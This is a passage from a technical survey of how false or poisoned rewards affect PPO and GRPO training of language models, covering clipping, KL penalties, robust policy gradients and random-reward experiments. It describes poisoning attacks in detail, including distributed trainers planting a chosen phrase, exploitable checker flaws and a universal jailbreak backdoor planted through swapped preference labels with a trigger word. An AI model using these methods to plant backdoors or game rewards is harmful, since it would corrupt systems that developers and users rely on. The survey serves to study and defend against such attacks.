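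They also tested it under attack. Several computers trained copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 and shared their answers, 12 to a prompt. The malicious computers supplied answers that contained unwanted content and still earned full marks, rather than forging rewards, but the effect on the normalisation is the same. When they supplied a quarter of the answers in every group, they made honest models insert a chosen phrase in almost all their answers within 40 iterations. This attack failed at very low shares. In another attack, the malicious computers supplied whole groups of answers, with false arithmetic as the unwanted content. That attack lost little of its strength at low shares, which agrees with the formula, since an attacker who supplies a whole group can choose $p$ freely, however few groups they control.

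### From one score to every token

The effect of a forged score on earlier tokens in PPO depends on GAE's $\lambda$. In Huang and colleagues' setting, with 53 tokens and $\lambda=0.95$, a forged excess of 50 adds 50 to the advantage of the last token and about 3.5 to the advantage of the first. The total added across all tokens is the same as adding 50 to about 19 tokens. With $\lambda=1$, the forged excess adds 50 to the advantage of each of the 53 tokens.

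The higher $\lambda$ that suits long reasoning answers therefore also carries a false reward further back. GRPO always applies it to every token equally.

A false score can arise without an attacker if the program reads the score from the wrong token. The reward model learns to score only the marker that ends the answer, and its output at every other token is meaningless. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the score at the end marker was 0.65, while the outputs at earlier tokens were mostly between −2 and −7. To guard against this, they give any answer that lacks the marker a fixed reward of −1. The rule also prevents a corrupted reward model from rewarding answers that lack the marker.

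### A baseline that learns the false reward

The value model learns to predict false rewards as well as true ones. The effect of a false reward depends on which answers receive it. If a corrupted reward model adds the same bonus to every answer to a prompt, the value model eventually includes the bonus in its prediction and the advantages return to normal. In GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes such a bonus immediately.

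A bonus for one kind of answer can change the policy even when the value model is accurate. Suppose the reward model gives 5 to a planted behaviour and 1 to ordinary answers, and the program neither normalises nor clips. While 10% of the answers show the behaviour, an accurate value model predicts $0.1\cdot5+0.9\cdot1=1.4$, so the planted behaviour has an advantage of 3.6 and ordinary answers have −0.4. Once 90% of the answers show it, the prediction is 4.6, and the advantages are 0.4 and −3.6. The planted behaviour now gains little further reinforcement, but the policy has already adopted it, and each ordinary answer is strongly penalised.

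If the attacker stops at this point and the planted behaviour earns 0, the advantage of that behaviour becomes −4.6, while that of ordinary answers stays at −3.6. Ordinary answers correctly rank higher again, but training lowers the probability of both kinds of answer until the value model has unlearned the false reward.

The value model normally minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the observed return, so the gradient grows in proportion to the error and a forged reward of 50 can dominate a batch. The standard OpenAI implementation that Engstrom and colleagues examined also clips this loss, so an answer stops contributing to the gradient once the prediction has moved a distance $\varepsilon$ toward its target. With Huang and colleagues' setting of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a prediction by 5 takes roughly 25 rounds of rollouts. This protects the value model from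 a single forgery, but if the false reward keeps returning, the baseline lags behind and the policy keeps receiving a large advantage.

Clipping the raw reward protects both the policy and the value model. Normalising the advantages does not protect the value model, because the program normalises them after computing the returns used to train that model.

### What PPO's clipping limits

Engstrom and colleagues point out that clipping does not affect the first update of each round, because $\rho$ starts at 1. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout because it randomly alters the probabilities, which would make $\rho$ differ from 1 before any learning.

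The size of the first step depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so even a very large gradient moves a weight by only a few times the learning rate in one step. Momentum repeats part of that movement over the next steps, and the inflated estimate shrinks updates from genuine rewards for longer. Many programs also scale down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, which was 0.5 in the implementation that Engstrom and colleagues examined. Scaling doesn't change the gradient's direction, so a forged reward that dominates the gradient still dominates it afterwards.

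Clipping can take effect from the second step on, but *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that it does not strictly bound the ratio, because updates for other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further outside the clipping range. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), a simulated walking robot was trained with a clipping range of 0.1, which is meant to keep ratios between about 0.9 and 1.1, but they went as high as 4.5 and as low as 0.007.

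Engstrom and colleagues also found ratios beyond the limit throughout training on Humanoid, another simulated robot, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. Averages like this may be a poor measure of the effect of a single forged reward, which acts most directly on the tokens of one answer. The researchers then removed clipping and retuned the other settings. Scores were about the same on two of three robot tasks and 13% lower on the third. Clipping evidently does less to limit changes in the policy than its prominence in descriptions of PPO suggests.

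With one update per batch, clipping never acts, but the program uses each forged reward only once. More passes over the batch allow clipping to act but also reuse the forged reward. Huang and colleagues make four passes with one update each, so a forged reward contributes up to four times, and clipping can interrupt it only from the second pass on. More passes also increase overshoot, since the spread of ratios in the 2022 study depended strongly on the number of passes.

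Clipping does not accumulate across rounds either. Suppose a false reward keeps returning and each round stops exactly at a ratio of 1.2. After twenty rounds, the token's probability has grown by a factor of

$$1.2^{20}\approx 38,$$

enough to turn a 1% chance into 38%. Huang and colleagues' training runs generate a million answers in batches of 512, which makes almost 2,000 rounds, so twenty rounds are about 1% of a run. A single forged reward can't do this, because the program discards its batch after one round. A corrupted reward model can, since it returns the same false score whenever the behaviour appears.

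### Large ratios with negative advantages

Clipping is one-sided, so it does not fully limit how far a false reward that is too low can move the model. The table follows Liu and Chen's (2026) analysis in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*. PPO and GRPO use the same clipping rule.

| Advantage | Ratio | Does clipping apply? | Size of the token's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 | Yes, above $1+\varepsilon$ | At most $(1+\varepsilon)\lvert\hat A\rvert$ |
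| Positive | Below 1 | No | At most $\lvert\hat A\rvert$ |
| Negative | Below 1 | Yes, below $1-\varepsilon$ | At most $\lvert\hat A\rvert$ |
| Negative | Above 1 | No | Unbounded |

In the last case the gradient is $\rho\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so it grows with $\rho$. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the current one gives it 0.05, then $\rho$ is 50 and the token's gradient is weighted 50 times as heavily as at the start of the round. This can happen when someone forges a very low reward for a good answer. Honestly scored answers in the same batch raise the probability of its tokens, while the forged advantage acts to lower it. It can also happen if a rollout machine reports an old probability that is too low.

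Researchers noticed the problem early. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) reports that such terms destabilised PPO and adds an upper limit on the ratio. The usual remedy today is dual clipping, which sets a floor under the objective whenever the advantage is negative:

$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_t\big),\ c\,\hat A_t\Big),\qquad c>1.$$

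The usual value of $c$ is 3. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses dual clipping in a GRPO system for web agents. Without it, a single token that was improbable when generated could dominate the loss.

Dual clipping has a drawback when the training signal may be false. *UP* (2026) states explicitly that a token whose probability has risen above $c$ times its old value gets no further update when its advantage is negative. This blocks accurate corrections as well as exaggerated punishments. If $c = 3$ and false rewards have more than tripled a token's probability within a round, accurate negative advantages can't bring it back down until the next round begins.

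Liu and Chen argue that PPO suffers less from the gap than GRPO, because a value model evaluates each token separately and rarely gives a useful token a large negative advantage. Their argument assumes that the signs of the advantages are reliable, but a forged reward can reverse them. Value models may also evaluate single steps less accurately than the argument requires, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found in mathematics.

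Closing the gap seems to help training when the rewards are not manipulated. Liu and Chen's version of GRPO, which limits the ratio in all four cases, raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on three mathematics competitions from 17.5% to 20.7%. It also beat dual clipping with $c=3$. They did not test it against an attacker.

### Fixed and adaptive KL coefficients

With a fixed coefficient $\beta$, a large enough false reward outweighs the KL penalty. An adaptive coefficient keeps the KL divergence near a target. It rises when the policy drifts too far from the reference model and falls when the policy stays too close. A large false reward then drives up $\beta$, which limits the policy's total movement but also slows learning from correct rewards. A backdoor that needs little divergence barely affects the coefficient.

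Liu and colleagues describe another variation that keeps each token's KL term from falling below zero. Normally, a sampled token that has become less likely than it is under the reference model earns a small bonus, which helps restore its probability. Without the bonus, tokens that a false low reward has suppressed no longer get that help.

Blagoev and colleagues tested how well a fixed penalty in GRPO's loss protects against attack. With coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty gave little protection and slowed useful learning. The result does not carry over directly to PPO, where the penalty is normally part of the reward.

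### What ablations of PPO found

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues carried out the most detailed ablation of PPO for language models, training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model and changing one part of the algorithm at a time. Their basic PPO collapsed without any attack. The reward kept rising while the model settled into long, repetitive answers that human judges did not prefer. The experiments are useful here because the policy had in effect found false rewards.

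| Part of PPO | Result in Zheng and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No clear benefit |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | More stable, but tight limits only delayed the collapse |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar to rewards, but harder to tune |
| Clipping the probability ratio | Different limits made little difference |
| KL penalty of 0.05 per token | Essential for long, stable runs |
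| Bonus for varied output (entropy bonus) | Could work, but a 10% change in one setting made training fail |
| Limiting the length of the gradient | Little difference |
| Starting the value model from the reward model or the fine-tuned model | Similar final results |
| Training the value model before the policy | More stable |

They advise controlling instability through the reward, and they warn against combining every safeguard because clipping the advantages and clipping the value loss interfered with each other. The arithmetic of forged rewards is another reason to act on the reward, since doing so protects both the policy and the value model.

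Some of these findings conflict with other work. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO needed reward scaling to get its best results on robots. Anthropic used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and saw no significant effect from the penalty. Huang and colleagues found that normalising the rewards made summaries shorter and that the judge model preferred them less often, although the difference in preference disappeared among summaries of similar length. They also trained each model with four random seeds. Two runs of their smallest model drifted far from the reference model and earned higher rewards than the others, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. A low KL coefficient or an unlucky seed can therefore cause damage that closely resembles the effects of an attack.

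### The same false reward in different programs

These choices differ between libraries, and readers can't tell which were made just from knowing that a paper used PPO. OpenAI Baselines, a collection written for games and robots, clips rewards, usually at 5 or 10. OpenAI's first code for language models normalises the token rewards without shifting their mean, then normalises the advantages. Huang and colleagues make the reward normalisation optional. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPO in TRL, a popular open library, normalises the advantages and that TRL's documentation calls this important.

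A forged reward of 50 therefore reaches the advantage calculation as 5 or 10 in one program and at full size in another. The limit can also change between experiments in the same program. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned PPO without ratio clipping, the best settings they found clipped rewards at 2.5 on one robot task, 10 on another and 30 on the third. They chose those limits for performance, and the largest would let through a forged reward twelve times as large as the smallest would.

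## How much false reward can a whole training run absorb?

When a false reward recurs in every round, the KL penalty is the main limit on its effect over a whole run. The formula for the optimal policy, from the comparison of PPO with DPO, shows how large such a reward must be to change the outcome of a sufficiently long run.

### What the KL penalty permits

The formula follows from rewriting the RLHF objective for a single prompt:

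$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

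Adding a false bonus $b$ to every answer that shows a certain behaviour multiplies the odds of that behaviour by $e^{b/\beta}$ at the optimum. A bonus of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and by about 7 at $\beta=0.5$. This bonus is modest, because in the Bradley–Terry model an answer with it wins 73% of comparisons with an otherwise equal one.

The table shows how common the behaviour becomes at the optimum with a false bonus of 1.

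| Probability with honest rewards | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.9% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

The bonus needed to raise a behaviour from probability $p$ to one half is $\beta\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, that is 6.9 at $\beta=0.5$, 1.4 at $\beta=0.1$, and 0.014 at $\beta=0.001$, the value Anthropic used. The bonus grows only logarithmically with rarity, so a behaviour a thousand times rarer needs just 0.69 more at $\beta=0.1$.

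The penalty does slow the attacker down. Once the probability of the behaviour has risen from $p$ to $q$, the remaining incentive to raise it further is

$$b-\beta\ln\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}.$$

With $b=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $p=0.0001$, the incentive starts at 1, falls to 0.54 when 1% of the answers show the behaviour, and reaches zero at 69%. An attacker who wants the behaviour in more than 69% of answers needs a larger bonus. Clipping the reward at 5 still allows a bonus of 5, which multiplies the odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

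A finite run may stop well short of the optimum. PPO can reinforce only answers that the policy generates, and a one-in-a-million behaviour would appear about once in a run of a million answers. For very rare behaviours, this limit probably protects the model better than the penalty does.

Hiding the behaviour behind a rare trigger doesn't change the optimum, because the optimum is determined separately for each prompt. If 1% of prompts contain the trigger, the bonus and the penalty on those prompts are both weighted by 1%, so they balance at the same point. But the average KL divergence stays small. Raising the behaviour's probability from 0.01% to 69% adds 5.7 nats of KL divergence on triggered prompts but only 0.057 nats to the average over all prompts.

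### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the measured reward $U$ into the true quality $V$ and an error $X$ that can be extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of $t$. They prove that if the rewards of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while their KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

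The proof raises the probability of all answers with rewards above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and scales down the rest. The average reward rises by at least about $c$, at a cost in KL divergence of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

For $c=10$ and the heavy tail $\Pr(U>t)=1/t^3$, the KL divergence is about 0.15 at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.0003 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. With the light tail $\Pr(U>t)=e^{-t}$, it is about 10 at both thresholds, because extreme rewards are so rare that the policy must diverge much further to produce them.

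If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference model can't give much better answers than that model does, even though its measured reward is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that PPO finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. They concede that independence seems to fail in practice. It is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality, because if errors vary widely among mediocre answers and are absent elsewhere, the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors.

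To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

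These tests used reward models that nobody had tampered with, but a malicious supplier could create a heavy tail on purpose. Clipping prevents this failure because it bounds the reward, which removes the heavy tail, but it still allows the ordinary bonus calculated above.

### Guarantees when some episodes are corrupt

The KL calculation assumes that the false reward is consistent. Robust statistics instead studies how much damage an adversary can do by corrupting a limited share of the data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) answered this question for reinforcement learning in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*.

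The adversary knows the environment and the learning algorithm and sees everything that has happened so far. After each action, it may replace the reward and the next state with anything. The only limit is that it may corrupt at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all training episodes. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to PPO's clipping range.) The measure of success is the optimality gap, the difference in expected total reward between the best policy and the learned one.

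No algorithm can always get this gap below order $\varepsilon$, even with unlimited data. For every algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to come within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

of the best policy, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The proof uses two environments that no single policy can handle well and that the adversary can make look alike. Imagine a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the second pays out 49% of the time in one world and 51% in the other. By altering about 1% of the plays, an adversary can make the second machine appear to pay half the time in both worlds. The player then can't tell which machine is better.

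Natural policy gradient (NPG), an older method closely related to TRPO, has some robustness built in. Zhang and colleagues analyse a version that describes each state $s$ and action $a$ by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$. In every iteration, it fits a linear regression to estimates $\hat Q$ of the total future reward and shifts the policy toward actions with high fitted values:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_{\|w\|\le W}\sum_i\big(\hat Q_i-w^\top\phi(s_i,a_i)\big)^2,\qquad \pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,\hat w^\top\phi(s,a)}$$

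Here $\eta$ is the step size and $W$ limits the length of $w$. If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, a corrupt episode can shift the regression only so far, and the mean squared error stays of order $\varepsilon$. The optimality gap grows with the square root of that error, which gives the guarantee

$$\text{gap}\ \lesssim\ W\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and an error that shrinks with more data. $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the starting states cover the situations that the best policy meets.

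This argument fails when false rewards are unbounded, because a single huge value can shift the regression by any amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace ordinary regression with SEVER, a filtering method from robust statistics, and call the result filtered policy gradient (FPG). SEVER fits the regression and computes how each episode pulls on the fit. It then finds the direction in which these pulls vary most and gives each episode an outlier score, which is the squared difference between its pull and the average pull along that direction. If the average score is low enough, SEVER stops. Otherwise it draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, discards the episodes at or above it, and fits again.

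SEVER's filtering works because a small group of episodes can move the fit far only if their individual effects on it are large, which makes the effects across episodes vary widely in that direction. The regression error after filtering is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the optimality gap is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. At 1% corruption, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 0.01, the NPG guarantee is 0.1 and the FPG guarantee is 0.32. FPG doesn't need $\varepsilon$ as an input, but SEVER stops working if the corrupt share in an iteration exceeds a fixed limit.

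Zhang and colleagues built FPG on TRPO and tested it on six robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their attack corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by whichever number between 1 and 64 did the most damage, which was always 64. Ordinary TRPO failed completely on all six tasks. FPG did about as well as TRPO without an attack. In a demonstration with a multiplier of 100, the simulated HalfCheetah learned to run backwards when trained with TRPO, but still learned to run forwards with FPG.

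On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO learned normally when the multiplier was 4 or less. Weak attacks could get past the filter but did little harm, and the filter caught more of the corrupt episodes as the multiplier grew.

### What separates this theory from PPO on a language model

The proofs assume that total future reward is a linear function of known features and that there are few actions. Neither assumption holds for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\gamma=0.99$ and $W=\kappa=1$, the NPG bound at 1% corruption is about 32,000, although total reward in this setting can't exceed 100. If we ignore the hidden constants, the bound drops below that maximum only when fewer than one episode in ten million is corrupt. Treating the whole answer as one action removes the long horizon but makes the number of actions enormous.

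PPO also updates the policy differently, taking clipped gradient steps on a neural network instead of solving a regression. Zhang and colleagues list a robust version of PPO as an open question. SEVER would need a lot of memory at this scale because it compares the full gradients of individual episodes. For 512 answers and a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradients alone would occupy about 7 terabytes at two bytes per number.

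A more basic mismatch is that the guarantee concerns average reward. If a trigger appears in 1% of prompts, a policy that fails on all of them loses about 1% of the achievable reward. Even the best possible algorithm can't rule out a loss of this size, which is of order $\varepsilon$, so a backdoor can succeed completely without violating any of these bounds.

### Random rewards that improved a model

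False rewards look almost harmless in some experiments on language models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several substitutes for the correctness reward. The model initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Answers that earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
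| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Answers in the requested format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the random and wrong rewards, or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the substitute rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

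Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to something the model already did. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code, and those answers were correct far more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to about 96%. Making the model start every answer with a statement that it would use Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

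Shao and colleagues use clipping to explain how a random reward can strengthen a habit. Random advantages average zero, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes on a token cancel out over time. Clipping upsets this balance by giving common tokens more room to grow. A token with probability 0.6 can rise to 0.72 before it stops contributing, whereas one with probability 0.01 stops at 0.012. When the researchers disabled clipping in three ways, the reliable gain disappeared, although some unclipped runs still improved by chance. They offered clipping as a hypothesis in the first version of the paper and present it as the explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026.

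Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the GRPO experiment with the same main settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, the model often improved with clipping off and sometimes declined with it on. Random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply when the gradients exploded around step 150.

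Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so it measures how much a strong model has to lose but doesn't explain why it gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a direct counterexample, in which two checkpoints of OLMo-2 trained on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, and one gained more than the other. The number of accidentally rewarded correct answers was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain the difference.

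A third explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used freshly generated arithmetic problems. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random or wrong rewards produced at most small, unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised answers in Qwen models and finds no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo.

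Memorisation probably accounts for much of the headline figure, but it doesn't explain every gain outside Qwen. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Random rewards can also do serious harm. In the small artificial tasks of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), these rewards made the model's output more random and destroyed its abilities when the training prompts were broad.

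Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower reasoning scores considerably with PPO, as with GRPO, while scores stayed flat with RLOO and a related method, REBEL. Pure noise may therefore change a PPO model's scores a lot, so a rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the rewards were accurate.

### Flipping a share of the rewards

More realistic experiments leave part of the signal intact. In the main one with PPO, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with $\lambda=1$ and no KL penalty. They reversed the reward of every answer for a random share of the questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for unaltered rewards. At 50%, training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, according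 to Gupta and Joshi.

The threshold of one half follows from a short calculation. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability $e_+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $e_-$, the average reward of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$J=1-e_+-e_-.$$

At a 40% flip rate, $J=0.2$, so the signal is weak but still more likely to reward a correct answer than a wrong one. At 50%, $J$ is zero, and beyond that the signal is more likely to reward a wrong answer. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this with GRPO on programming problems, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi give its results at $J=0.3$ as 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8% for accurate rewards. The kind of error therefore matters even when $J$ is the same.

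Random errors do more damage when training includes a KL penalty. Since the optimum depends only on the average reward, flipping shrinks the factor that favours correct answers from $e^{1/\beta}$ to $e^{J/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, a 40% flip rate reduces it from 22,000 to 7, just as raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would. Longer training can't recover this loss. This effect may partly explain why *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which trained with a KL penalty and a fixed budget, found larger losses than Lv's team did. Gupta and Joshi put the loss from its independent flips at 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also left out ratio clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

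Lv and colleagues also used PPO with learned reward models on open-ended questions, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. A reward model that judged 85% of the test answers correctly produced a policy only slightly better than the one trained with a 75% accurate reward model, winning by a net 4% of comparisons. The policy trained with a 65% accurate reward model was clearly worse.

### Random errors and chosen errors

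These results show that training can tolerate errors the policy can't predict. If a checker accepts a random 5% of wrong answers, a wrong answer earns 0.05 on average and a correct one earns 1, so solving the problem still earns the most reward. Now suppose the checker still accepts 5% of wrong answers at first, but they are the ones that contain a certain phrase. Writing the phrase earns as much as solving the problem and may be much easier. As the policy learns to write it, the error rate climbs from 5% toward 100%.

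Random errors also mostly cancel out. For a behaviour unrelated to correctness, 10,000 independent random errors push it up about as often as down, so their typical sum is only about 100 times a single push. If an attacker chooses all 10,000 to favour the behaviour, the sum is 10,000 times a single push. Consistency matters in the formula for the optimum for the same reason. With $\beta=0.1$, a bonus of 1 on every answer that shows the behaviour multiplies its odds by 22,000, but the same bonus on a random tenth of those answers multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

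Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes lie between these extremes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier evidence of robustness is unreliable because some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. With those correct labels removed, it found that the damage under GRPO grew steadily with the share of wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss over five mathematics benchmarks of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%. The objection doesn't affect Lv's experiment, which reversed the rewards instead of changing the labels.

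Lv's team also tested a predictable false reward with PPO. They rewarded the model for using 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to a peak of 70.2% because the phrases tended to accompany useful reasoning. It then fell because the model had learned to keep revisiting its earlier reasoning until it ran out of space to answer.

A reward with no such connection to good work can be far more destructive. Gupta and Joshi describe RLVR experiments on arithmetic in which the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a checker without the flaw. Accepting answers that opened with "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%, and the model didn't exploit a version of the flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward a flaw earned and how often the untrained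 model already triggered it. An attacker who corrupts preference data can choose a behaviour that is both highly rewarded and already common, so the share of random errors a run can tolerate is a poor guide to the share of deliberate errors it can tolerate.

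## Does poisoned preference data survive PPO training?

A few hundred false preference labels can corrupt a reward model, but in the best-known experiment, changing the policy that PPO trained with that model took about ten times as many. Later work suggests that this gap depends on the attacker's goal and the length of training.

### A jailbreak backdoor in Llama 2

Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests on any subject. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, now several generations old, and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference dataset. Each of its roughly 42,500 entries has a label marking the less harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr added a trigger word to the prompt in a random share of entries and swapped the labels in those entries, so that the more harmful answer was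 marked as better.

The table shows how often the resulting reward models gave the less harmful answer the higher score.

| Share of entries poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
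| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, the 7B reward model agrees with the annotators 73% of the time, so if the trigger exactly reversed its ranking, its accuracy would fall to about 27%. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, only 212 entries, moves accuracy with the trigger two thirds of the way from 73% to 27%, and poisoning 10% makes the reversal nearly complete. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changes, so a developer who tests the reward model on ordinary data would not notice the poisoning. Six other trigger strings, one of them a single character, worked about as well.

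Rando and Tramèr then trained policies of both sizes with PPO for one pass over the prompts, always using a 7B reward model. They had each policy answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. They then removed the trigger from the prompts, so that it could not affect the scores, and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model.

The backdoor appeared in both policies at a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 2,100 entries, and became stronger at 10%. Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. But in a project like InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors, two people working together could supply that share if everyone did the same amount of work.

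Average scores on prompts without the trigger held steady, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. But in some of the published samples, the policies with 10% poisoning answered ordinary prompts with only an ellipsis. An ellipsis is harmless but useless, so a helpfulness test might have exposed a problem that the harmlessness score missed. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training sometimes produced degenerate text.

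At a 3% poisoning rate, the backdoor survived when PPO made a second pass over the prompts, although the result was weaker than with 5% and a single pass. It also survived at 3% when only conversations about murder were poisoned. That backdoor worked well on prompts about murder but generalized poorly to other harmful subjects.

### Why PPO filters the attack

A trigger's rarity does not change the optimum, so if the attack fails below 5%, either the false reward is too weak or the run ends before the policy gets near the optimum. Both probably contribute.

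At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the 7B reward model scores the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which is close to chance. It has mostly stopped rewarding refusals on these prompts, but it doesn't consistently reward the policy for complying. At higher poisoning rates, the harmful answer scores higher in more of the pairs and by larger margins.

The length of the run matters because PPO can only reinforce harmful answers that the policy generates itself. The policy sees 199 ordinary prompts for every triggered one at a 0.5% rate, and 19 at 5%. All these prompts update the same weights, so learning to refuse on ordinary prompts can also make the policy refuse on triggered ones, which makes harmful answers even rarer. A second pass gives the policy more time to learn to answer harmfully when the trigger is present, which is consistent with the success at 3%.

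Rando and Tramèr offer a different hypothesis. Human annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate noisy labels, and this tolerance may also protect it from poisoning. Their results count against this as the main explanation, because the reward model is the part that learns from the noisy labels, and poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt it.

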